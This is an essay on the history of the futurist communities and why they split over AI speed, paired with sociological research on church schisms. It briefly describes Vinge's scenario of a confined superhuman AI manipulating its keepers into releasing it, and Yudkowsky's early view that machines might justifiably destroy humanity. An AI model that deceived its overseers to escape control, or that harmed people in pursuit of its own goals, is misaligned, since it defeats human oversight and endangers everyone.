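# Schism and identity among transhumanists, rationalists and accelerationists

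## The groups and what they disagree about

Transhumanists, rationalists and accelerationists belong to overlapping futurist communities that grew out of magazines and email lists in the late 1980s and 1990s, many of them in California. Their members expected technology to remake human life within decades, and many came to think that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause most of the change. The communities have since divided, most visibly over how fast to build it. The safety-focused camp believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its development needs constraints, while the accelerationist camp believes that faster development is good and that attempts to slow it do more harm than AI will. The dispute began among hobbyists but has reached boardrooms and legislatures, because people in or near these communities founded or funded several of the companies that now build the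 most capable AI.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people expect AGI to be followed by the singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people make further change too fast to foresee. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

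The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual word for it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their machines, or biologists improving the human brain.

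Good had also said that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes the sentence without that condition. Alignment is roughly the problem of meeting the condition, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to keep doing so once it is more capable than they are. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition would cover a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them.

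### Who the groups are

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. In the 1970s and 1980s, enthusiasts for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had small, separate societies with little contact. The Extropians brought many of them together. Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The institute was libertarian at first, and it ran conferences and an email list where many people first came across transhumanist ideas. Its board closed it in 2006, declaring the mission "essentially completed".

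Plenty of transhumanists were not libertarians, though in the 1990s there were few organised transhumanists of any kind. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) listed the four groups that he knew of, one of them a Boston offshoot of the Extropians, and asked whether he had missed any. Three months later he announced another, the World Transhumanist Association, which he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded for transhumanists of all political views. In *Announcement*, a post to the Extropian email list, Bostrom (1998) said the association aimed to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline" and promised attention to the risks of the technologies as well as their benefits.

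Singularitarians came out of the same circles and narrowed the programme to one goal, creating greater-than-human intelligence. Their organiser was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer then about twenty years old. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks this goal desirable and works towards it. An Alignment Forum entry on the term records his recollection that he asked its coiner, Mark Plus, for "ownership of the word" and got it. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his backers set up the Singularity Institute. His *The Plan to Singularity* had a target date of 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better. Over the next few years he came to believe that a carelessly built AI would probably be lethal, and the institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from trying to hasten AI to working on its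 safety.

The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well, which he began in 2006 on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and moved in 2009 to a new site, LessWrong. Its members wanted to hold true beliefs and act effectively, and they thought both mattered most in dealing with the danger from AI. The leading figures had long been involved in transhumanism. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, who ran *Overcoming Bias*, had been a regular in the Extropian discussions. Many readers were new to the movement, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

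Effective altruism (EA) has mostly separate roots in academic philosophy and charity evaluation. Effective altruists look for where money or a career does the most good, and many of them started from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that distance makes no difference to the duty to help. The name dates from 2011, when two Oxford organisations, one for people pledging donations and one for people choosing careers, voted on what to call their joint body. Some effective altruists concluded that reducing existential risk does more good than anything else, which brought them together with the rationalists. EA also received far larger donations than the older groups ever had, above all from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

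The AI safety field is a line of work more than a community, covering alignment research and policy work meant to prevent catastrophe. The Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did much of the early work, and effective altruist donors later funded much of the field. Today it includes company staff, academics and civil servants, many of whom would not call themselves rationalists or effective altruists.

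Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers who wanted AI developed as fast as possible and without regulation. The name is a play on effective altruism. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles. The movement plainly owes something to the Extropians, who had also resisted restraints on technology, and to the British philosopher Nick Land, but it is much less clear how many of its followers had ever belonged to an older group. The accelerationist camp also includes many investors and officials who oppose slowing AI but have never used the e/acc label.

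The laboratories are companies, but they took ideas, staff and money from the movements. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met his backer Peter Thiel at an AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the founders. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the company's course as a "middle way" between careful people declining to build AI, which would lose the benefits or let authoritarian states get there first, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

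A few people, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom, are prominent in several of these groups. This is one reason the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat seven futurist ideologies as a single bundle. They call it TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). The leaders do overlap, but this is weaker evidence of a shared outlook among the members, many of whom arrived through charity or fan fiction and had never read the extropian magazine *Extropy*.

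### What the camps share and where they part

Both camps believe that AI will transform nearly everything, perhaps soon. People who think AI is an ordinary technology or a bubble are not part of this dispute. The camps also largely agree about the potential benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. An accelerationist would describe the harm of delay in much the same way.

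Vinge's 1993 essay contains the main premises of both sides. He thought no government could stop the singularity, because advances in automation give such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning them only ensures someone else gets them first. Accelerationists still argue this way, now usually about China. But Vinge also thought people would probably fail to control what they had built. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would not help much either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He counted human extinction among the possible results.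 So neither camp can easily claim that it alone stayed faithful to the early texts.

The groups disagree first about how likely catastrophe is. Proponents of e/acc generally consider the existential risk from AGI negligible. Views in the safety-focused camp range from Amodei's, which is roughly that the danger is serious but manageable, to Yudkowsky's, which is that building AGI with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

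Accelerationists and the safety-focused camp tend to disagree about whether competition would help control AGI. Many accelerationists say that if AGI turned out to be dangerous, a market full of competing AGIs would contain the danger better than a government could. Vinge's argument about rules implies that competition instead rewards people for removing safeguards. The safety-focused camp mostly agrees with Vinge, but is divided over whether slowing down would give researchers enough time to solve alignment or whether a halt is necessary.

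The last disagreement is about whether it would be a loss if machines replaced people. Verdon and some others in e/acc want intelligence and civilisation to spread through the universe, and do not much mind whether humans are the ones spreading them. Most of the safety-focused camp finds this appalling, though Yudkowsky was once much closer to this view. In 2000 he allowed that superintelligent machines with no fondness for humanity might break people up into "spare atoms", and added that perhaps the machines would be right in that case. He had earlier been sure that a superintelligent being would also be supremely ethical. Observing how AI systems behave could in principle change someone's mind about the odds of catastrophe or the prospects for control, but it is hard to see what observation would settle whether a universe of contented machines is a good replacement for people.

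### How things stand in December 2026

The groups used to argue about distant machines, but the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms.

The camps have also become harder to tell apart. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026 and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed with him within nine hours. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, backed pacing from the accelerationist side, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Some of the safety-focused camp find Amodei too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second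 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that all will turn out well if everyone does their job.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute |
| 1993 | Vinge predicts greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years |
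| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and his backers set up the Singularity Institute |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes; *Overcoming Bias* begins |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2010 | Hassabis and colleagues found DeepMind |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
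| May 2022 | Four pseudonymous writers launch e/acc |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and EA loses a major funder |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| September 2026 | Leaders of four rival laboratories endorse a slower pace |
| December 2026 | Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's second essay on pacing |

It is not obvious why people who agree on so much keep dividing. Members tend to explain it by belief and by identity, seeing themselves as people who take the danger seriously or who refuse to be frightened. Outside critics more often point to money and control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a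 former Trump administration official who opposes slowing down, dared the laboratories to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules in their own favour.

If these groups split over belief and identity, people should leave when their views change, and those who agree should end up together. If they split over organisation and power, splits should happen where there is something to control, such as a board seat or a budget, and people with nearly the same views should end up in rival groups. In September 2026, four men announced on social media that they agreed, and went on running competing companies. This is only weak evidence against the belief explanation, because companies compete whatever their leaders think and the posts were all made in one day. The older splits are a better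 test of the two explanations.

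## What a schism is and why groups split

A schism is the division of a group into two or more, each with its own organisation and some of the original members. Most research on schisms is about churches, which split often and leave good records when they do. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, treat a church schism as a transfer of congregations, in which activists create a new national organisation that wins the loyalty and money of some congregations that had supported the old one. It is not a schism when a minister leaves alone, or when a faction complains for decades but stays.

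Leaving together also seems to differ psychologically from leaving alone. In *When "we" leave "them"* (2019), Wagoner, Barreto and Rinella studied 284 people and found that a schism has two components, leaving as a subgroup and forming a new whole. In another study, of 261 people, the psychological processes behind wanting to leave alone differed from those behind supporting a schism, so many separate resignations are poor evidence that a group has split.

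Four questions help to decide whether a particular quarrel was a schism:

1. Was there one body before?
2. Did a subset of its members leave together?
3. Did they build a rival organisation?
4. Do both sides claim the original purpose?

A counter-movement, which forms to oppose another movement, is not a schism, because most of its members never belonged to the movement they oppose. *Ministering at the Altar of Slavery* (George, 2023) describes an example from the United States in the 1830s, when abolitionists began to demand an immediate end to slavery and its defenders organised in response and developed biblical arguments for slavery. The two sides had never been one movement, but both had followers in the Methodist and Baptist churches, and those churches split. A movement and its counter-movement can therefore cause a schism in a third body that contains members of both.

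In a friendly spin-off, people leave with the parent group's blessing to do something it does not want to do itself, so the two groups are not rivals and do not dispute who is the true heir. But claims that a split was friendly deserve some suspicion. *From Fault Line to Group Fission* (Hart and Van Vugt, 2006) cites a North American survey which estimated that one in five businesses began as a breakaway from a parent organisation, and reports from management studies that intense conflict nearly always comes before such a break.

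In an expulsion, the parent group decides who leaves. If the people it expels take other members with them and set up a rival group, that is also a schism. Gradual drift is the most common way for a group to lose members and the hardest to notice, because people lose interest one at a time and few announce it.

The question about the original purpose is the strictest of the four, and Sutton and Chaves do not include it in their definition. Their data suggest that breakaway groups usually meet that test anyway. In every schism they recorded, the people who left kept the name of their denominational family, such as Methodist or Lutheran.

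### Sects, cults and social class

Sociologists of religion use "sect" as a neutral term for a breakaway group of this kind. *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (Pitchford, Bader and Stark, 2001) restates the usual definitions, which come from Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. A church is a religious organisation that supports the norms of the society around it, while sects and cults are at odds with those norms. A sect has traditional beliefs because it broke away from a church in a dispute over belief or practice. A cult has novel beliefs, which somebody either invented or brought in from another society. By these definitions, Catholicism is a cult when missionaries take it to a non-Christian country, and the Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France. Outside sociology, "cult" is a term of abuse, and "new movement" has the same meaning without the insult.

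Applying the distinction takes historical evidence because it is about descent. Pitchford and her colleagues want researchers to record when a group split, over what issues, who led each side, how the leavers knew one another, and whether they thought the parent group too strict or not strict enough. They also want to know whether the leaders' ambitions were the main motive, which is sensible to ask because people who leave a group rarely give their own ambition as the reason.

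In *Social Sources of Denominationalism*, the theologian H. Richard Niebuhr (1929) called the attempt to tell churches apart mainly by their doctrines "artificial and fruitless". He held that American churches had divided along lines that had nothing to do with Christianity, between rich and poor, North and South, immigrant and native, and black and white, and that doctrine gave these divisions a respectable cover. He traced this pattern to the German peasants who took Luther's movement as a promise to live by the Sermon on the Mount, then found that political Protestantism applied the Sermon to them but not to their rulers.

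Niebuhr's view is easy to take too far. *Social Sources of Denominationalism*, a First Things essay on his book, objects that nobody can separate "society" from religion and politics and then call it the cause of both. Sutton and Chaves point out, more practically, that every denomination has rich and poor members, and members who disagree, but in most years most do not split. Something else has to explain why a particular denomination splits when it does.

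### Splits as resistance to the centre

Sutton and Chaves think the missing factor is consolidation, an attempt by national leaders to centralise authority or resources. Sometimes leaders tighten control over an existing organisation. A group of Baptists left the National Baptist Convention in 1915, for example, after it tried to take more control of its publishing board. Leaders may also found a new national body or merge old ones, which forces local congregations to support a more remote organisation. When three Methodist bodies merged in 1939, some southern congregations formed their own church because they refused to share a denomination with African Americans. In other cases, leaders try to make every congregation follow one policy. The Plymouth Brethren split in 1848 over a uniform rule on who could take communion with whom.

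To test this, they assembled the histories of 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations in the United States between 1890 and 1990. They counted 68 schisms, or about two every three years. They then used event-history models, which take yearly data on each denomination's size, age and other features, and on whether it split that year. The models estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the rate of splitting.

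Larger denominations split more often. A tenfold increase in membership is associated with a schism rate about 2.7 times as high, though Sutton and Chaves cannot tell whether this is because larger denominations have more varied members or because they are harder to control. Denominations in the main liberal federation, the National Council of Churches or its predecessor, split about 70 per cent less often than others of the same size and age. Membership of a conservative federation made no difference, so Sutton and Chaves attribute the lower rate to liberal tolerance of disagreement rather than to federation itself.

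Conditions outside the denominations did not seem to affect schism. As they had predicted, the researchers found no effect from the resource environment, which they measured by things like church membership in the whole population and the rate of business failures. They also found no effect from wars, immigration or recent schisms elsewhere, though they had expected one. Money may still matter to schism, because they measured how much money and how many potential members there were in the country, not who controlled a denomination's budget.

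The most striking result is about time. For a body whose last major event was its founding or a merger, their final model gives the yearly rate of schism as

r = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 × log(years since founding or merger))

and for a body whose last major event was a schism it gives

r = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 × log(years since schism)).

The logarithm must be the natural one, because Sutton and Chaves report that the two curves meet at about 20 years. With base 10 they would not meet for more than 900 years. One year after a founding the logarithm is zero, so the rate is exp(−6.180), or 0.21 per cent a year. After ten years the logarithm is 2.303, which multiplied by 0.451 gives 1.04. Subtracting this from −6.180 gives an exponent of −7.22 and a rate of 0.07 per cent a year, about a third of the rate at one year.

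| Years since the event | Yearly risk after a founding or merger | Yearly risk after a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

These risks look tiny because the formulas leave out size, so they apply to a 1,000-member body outside the liberal federation. With a million members, every figure in the table would be about 20 times as large. A merged church of that size would have a risk of about 4 per cent in its first year and 1.5 per cent in its tenth.

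A recent schism, by contrast, makes another somewhat less likely, presumably because the people who disagreed most are no longer in the same organisation. Both effects fade within about 20 years. Sutton and Chaves suggest that this is because 20 years is roughly one generation, and the adults who resent a new arrangement either leave or do not pass their resentment on to their children.

The statistics support the consolidation theory less firmly than the paper's conclusion implies. The paper tested direct measures of centralisation, such as changes in the number of central offices and in the share of them that did administrative work, and none had a significant effect. The separate estimates for mergers ran opposite to the theory's prediction but were too imprecise to mean much, so the paper treated mergers and foundings alike. The data show fairly clearly that newly formed bodies split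 more than settled ones. Resistance to central control would explain that, but new organisations are fragile for plenty of other reasons. The case histories are better evidence for the theory.

### The Methodists and slavery

American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since they organised as a church in 1784. That year they banned members from holding slaves, then postponed the ban indefinitely when southerners objected. In 1816 their governing body, the General Conference, compromised by barring slaveholders from church office only if state law allowed them to free their slaves. James Andrew, a bishop from Georgia, later acquired enslaved people through inheritance and marriage. Georgia law did not allow him to free them, so he had not broken the rule. The General Conference acted against him anyway in 1844, and within two years the southerners had a separate church.

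Sutton and Chaves stress the timing. The disagreement was sixty years old, so it cannot by itself explain a split in the 1840s. The centre had now begun trying to enforce a position on it.

George's more detailed history makes this less clear-cut, because the disagreement was already getting worse. The church censured two abolitionist ministers in 1836, and its bishops made silence about slavery a condition of holding office, but each attempt to quieten the abolitionists produced more protest. The number who left in 1841 to form the Wesleyan Methodist Church shocked the leadership. Southerners, who had once asked the church only to tolerate slavery, now wanted it to declare slavery morally right. By 1844 the leaders expected a schism whatever they decided about Andrew. On this account, the ruling determined when the church split but did little to cause the split.

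George also compared the Methodists and Baptists, who split, with the Episcopalians and the Disciples of Christ, who did not. In all four churches, some members opposed slavery and the leaders tried to silence them. The Episcopal leaders succeeded. In 1834 a mob wrecked the church of Peter Williams, a Black abolitionist priest, and his bishop responded by telling him to resign from the American Anti-Slavery Society. George found no petition about slavery in the records of the Episcopal General Convention before the Civil War, whereas the Methodists had to accept petitions and, by custom, put people from opposing sides on the committees that considered them. The Disciples were formally as decentralised as the Baptists, but their surviving founder, Alexander Campbell, ridiculed abolitionists in the influential magazine he edited, and a single secretary decided who got missionary posts.

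A strong central authority can therefore prevent a schism, and a weak one that tries to impose rules may provoke one. This would also help explain why Sutton and Chaves found no difference between churches with and without bishops, because a church's constitution is a poor guide to who actually has power in it. The same is probably true of movements that grew up around one founder's magazine or blog.

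### Splits as a defence of identity

Social psychologists begin with the members who are thinking of leaving. In *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, Sani and Reicher (2000) studied a video and a booklet made for a rally of Forward in Faith, an organisation opposed to the ordination of women as priests in the Church of England. The campaigners argued that ordaining women altered the essence of the Church, both in doctrine and by cutting it off from other Christians, and that its existence was at stake. Whether they meant to stay and fight or to leave depended on whether they expected to be heard.

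Sani and John Todman then turned this into a model and tested it in *Should we stay or should we go?* (2002), using data from 211 Church of England officials who opposed women priests. In the model, members first see a new norm as a fundamental change to something central to the group's identity. They come to feel that the change has subverted that identity, so that the group is no longer what they joined. As a result, they stop seeing the group as a single, unified thing (a quality psychologists call entitativity) and feel unable to make their dissent heard. Both effects strengthen their intention to leave.

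The data fitted the model. Because all 211 officials were on the same side of the argument, being for or against women priests cannot explain why some were closer to leaving than others. This is an advantage over studies that compare the two camps. But the study measured intentions, and many people who intend to leave a church never do. The steps may also happen in a different order, since someone who has already decided to leave has good reason to describe the group as divided and unwilling to listen.

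The model applies to politics as well as religion. Mazzuca, in *Leave or Remain?*, describes Sani and Reicher's earlier work on the Italian Communist Party, which split in 1991 after the fall of the Soviet regime. The faction that left believed that the party congress had undermined the party's communist identity. Mazzuca criticizes the model on the grounds that the same threat makes one member leave and another stay. In one of Mazzuca's own studies, contempt made people want to leave a majority they disagreed with, but anger did not. *Ideological asymmetries in morality predict schism intentions* (2023) reports four further studies, with 1,614 participants in total. They tested the prediction that liberals would be more willing to split after a violation of individual welfare or fairness, and conservatives after a violation of loyalty, authority or purity. Two of the studies fully supported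 the prediction, and two supported it only partly.

The idea that people leave when they cannot get a hearing is older than this research. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a group or firm in decline, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of change). Lowenstein (2025) explains the difference with a restaurant. A customer who says the hamburger is overcooked tells the restaurant what was wrong, while one who never comes back could have had any number of reasons. Exit is forceful, but it rules out using voice later. Where leaving is easy, complaining is hardly worth the trouble unless people are loyal, since loyalty, in Hirschman's words, "holds exit at bay".

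Whether loyal members stay in a group depends on what they are loyal to. The pilot studies in *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms*, a dissertation on extreme splinter groups, found that people more committed to a goal were also more willing to support breaking from a moderate group to join an extreme one. A member devoted to the organisation will stay and argue, but one equally devoted to its cause may be among the first to leave.

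### Telling the two explanations apart

The Methodist split fits both explanations, because an order from the centre is also a new norm. Cases that involve only a new norm or only more central control are more useful for comparing them. The Singularity Institute's turn from hastening AI to making it safe changed its purpose without giving its leaders power over anyone new. On the identity account, supporters who had joined to hasten AI should have felt betrayed, and some should have left together. The organisational account gives no reason to expect a split. In 2011, two Oxford charities consolidated by setting up a joint body, and gave effective altruism its name, without any obvious change of creed. Only the organisational account predicts a higher risk of schism in the following few years.

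The explanations also differ on who leaves and what would have kept them. If groups split because members resist the centre, the leaders of a breakaway should be people with something to protect, such as a local budget or a publishing board, and letting them keep it should be enough to keep them in the group. If groups split because members are defending an identity, people with nothing material to lose will leave too. A fair hearing might persuade them to stay, but offering them a budget would not help much.

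Neither body of research deals with anything much like an early transhumanist email list. Sutton and Chaves left out denominations that never reached 1,000 members, because reference books record them badly, so applying their formula to a group of 50 means extrapolating from much larger bodies. More importantly, a congregation has a building, a pastor and an income, and can change its allegiance as a unit, whereas readers of an online forum can follow a rival forum without leaving the first. Because leaving a forum is so easy, Hirschman's argument implies that drift should be more common than schism. The organisational theory should apply better where there was a payroll and a board to fight over, as at OpenAI when the founders of Anthropic left.

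The identity theory is hard to apply online for other reasons. A new norm in the Church of England could subvert centuries of shared doctrine, but people on an email list may never have agreed what the list was for. Since anyone can post, a lack of voice has to mean that moderators or funders ignore what people say. Much of the evidence is public statements by people explaining why they left. Like the rally booklet, these are meant to persuade, and someone who left for a better job could still claim to have left over betrayed principles.

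The closest thing to direct evidence on small secular groups comes from Hart and Van Vugt's experiments. In one, 104 students played an investment game in what they believed were teams of six. In each round, a player received £3 to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested, everyone earned a £5 bonus; otherwise the investors lost their money. The experimenters faked the results so that some players thought their team had mostly failed because too many people had kept their money, while others thought their team had mostly succeeded. In the first group, 51.9 per cent wanted to split into two teams of three, compared with 9.6 per cent in the second.

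The experimenters had also told some players that they shared tastes and opinions with only two of their teammates, and told others that they were similar to everyone. This had no detectable effect on whether players wanted to split, but it strongly affected whom they wanted to leave with. Of the players told they had two similar teammates, 84.3 per cent chose exactly those two, compared with 7.5 per cent of the other players who chose the same pair.

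The participants were strangers in a laboratory, and they shared a taste in films, not a creed. But they lost nothing by leaving, so they resemble members of an online forum more than Methodists. Whether they wanted to split depended on their quarrel over money, but who ended up on each side depended on similarity. If the futurist groups split in the same way, people on the same side would tend to share beliefs even when belief had not caused the split.

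## The Extropians and the first disagreements over AI, 1988–2006

The few hundred Extropians had little to hold them together except shared interests, and Max More and Tom Morrow worked hard to give them something to belong to. They started with the magazine. Its first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The email list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. Bostrom's history dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992, but the institute's closure letter, *Next Steps* (2006), gives 1990.

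More also wrote down what members were supposed to believe, and kept revising it. In the third version of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) called these beliefs one "brand" of transhumanist thinking, which left room for others.

The journalist Jim McClellan visited the group in Los Angeles for the British newspaper the *Observer*. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) reported about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people reading the email list, and an institute that consisted of an upstairs office in More's apartment. Members had a greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), a handshake that finished with both people reaching for the sky, and their own words, such as "cryocrastination" for putting off signing a cryonics contract. Some took new names as a first step towards remaking themselves. More was born Max O'Connor, and Mark Plus, who coined "singularitarian", also chose his name.

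These customs, which should have helped unite the group, seem to have reached mainly the Californians who met in person. In November 2001 one subscriber joked that he was upset that nobody had ever shown him the secret handshake. Another replied that More had invented it to help people with a shared outlook support one another, but that email was a poor medium for this and he himself had forgotten how it went. Graps (2001), in *extropians "handshake"*, recalled seeing it a couple of times but could not remember it either.

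The mailing list owed its influence to its members. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part, as did Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the artist Natasha Vita-More, who was president of the Extropy Institute when it closed. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, Max More objected to the suggestion that the group had achieved little, and said that Hal Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Finney received the first Bitcoin payment, but More's claim about who created it is a guess, since the inventor used a pseudonym.

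### The argument over Vinge's singularity

In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the list to agree on what the singularity was. People who expected one rarely meant the same thing by it, so he asked everyone to focus on Vinge's version and posted Vinge's replies.

Vinge had argued that progress would accelerate because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth. Even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, he thought the economy might double every two years, which would be extraordinary but perhaps still too slow for what Vinge had in mind.

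Hanson thought Yudkowsky had come closest to a coherent argument for something faster. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and that computers as capable as people take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

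after which computing power is infinite. The sum is right, but it assumes that doubling the amount of thought devoted to computer hardware halves the time to the next improvement. Hanson pointed out that far more people were designing hardware than fifty years before, and doubling times had not shrunk to match.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant the calculation only as an illustration. He argued that real machines would think better as well as faster, and that inventions such as molecular manufacturing would break the trend anyway. He also gave a personal reason for expecting a singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He said that with a computer as powerful as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years.

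In his own, more modest answers, Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff from many small connected systems. His second most likely outcome was a future in which people never learn to manage complex software, so there is no singularity. Hanson gave up on a focused discussion. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would follow once superhuman minds existed.

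The dispute was about how quickly AI would advance, and danger hardly came up. Speed does matter to safety, because people have little chance to correct a mistake if a machine goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful in a few hours. But nobody on the list had to decide anything in 1998, and the disagreement did not drive Hanson and Yudkowsky apart. In 2006 they were writing on the same blog.

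### A list for people in a hurry

Yudkowsky had wanted to reach the singularity quickly from the beginning. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading a sentence about the singularity, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Within weeks the list had a thread called *Singularity-worship*, in which another member wondered how Yudkowsky could be so sure.

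In April 1999 Yudkowsky set up a separate email list for people who shared the goal. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropian list the new list's parent and repeated three common complaints about it: members seldom discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and there were too many bad posts. The new list would be for projects, business plans and requests for help, and he would approve each subscriber himself. He particularly wanted internet tycoons. Because singularitarians had more brains than money, he was willing to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who thought they might be interested.

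The charter banned discussion of ethics, with minor exceptions, and of whether a given future was desirable in principle. It referred such questions back to the Extropians. The group was devoted to hastening superintelligence and considered these questions impractical, but more or less the same questions later changed its founder's mind.

Discussions on this list led to the Singularity Institute, according to Goertzel. Yudkowsky also started a more open list called SL4. The name stood for "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future people could contemplate calmly. Some of SL4's regulars later followed him to LessWrong.

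### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence quickly, because he believed it would understand what was right better than people do and would therefore do it. If nothing was really right or wrong, he reasoned, building one could not be wrong, so either way there was no reason to wait.

Yudkowsky had his first doubt in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he recalls realising that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins not to take his money for something Atkins would regret. He still thought he was fixing a small flaw in a good theory, and began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality.

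In April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropian list that his intended "small subpaper" on Friendly AI had reached 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the work it belonged to. In its table of contents, he put a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "Selective support". At this stage he wanted AI to be safe but did not want anyone to slow its development.

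Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of AI changed decisively in late 2002, while he was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all steered the future into a small part of what was possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. An AI of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a function that scores the outcomes. Someone could replace the scoring function with any other and the machine would pursue the new goal just as skilfully, so its skill alone would not make it pursue what is right.

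He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design meant anything, the AI would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nobody would use.

This argument removes a reason for confidence, but it does not by itself show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. To show that, Yudkowsky needed the further premise that the goals people could live with are a tiny fraction of all the goals a machine might have. He also had to give up his faith that the future would somehow turn out well. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes understanding for the first time that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for taking the risk. He decided that the only policy that would have saved him while he was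 ignorant was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

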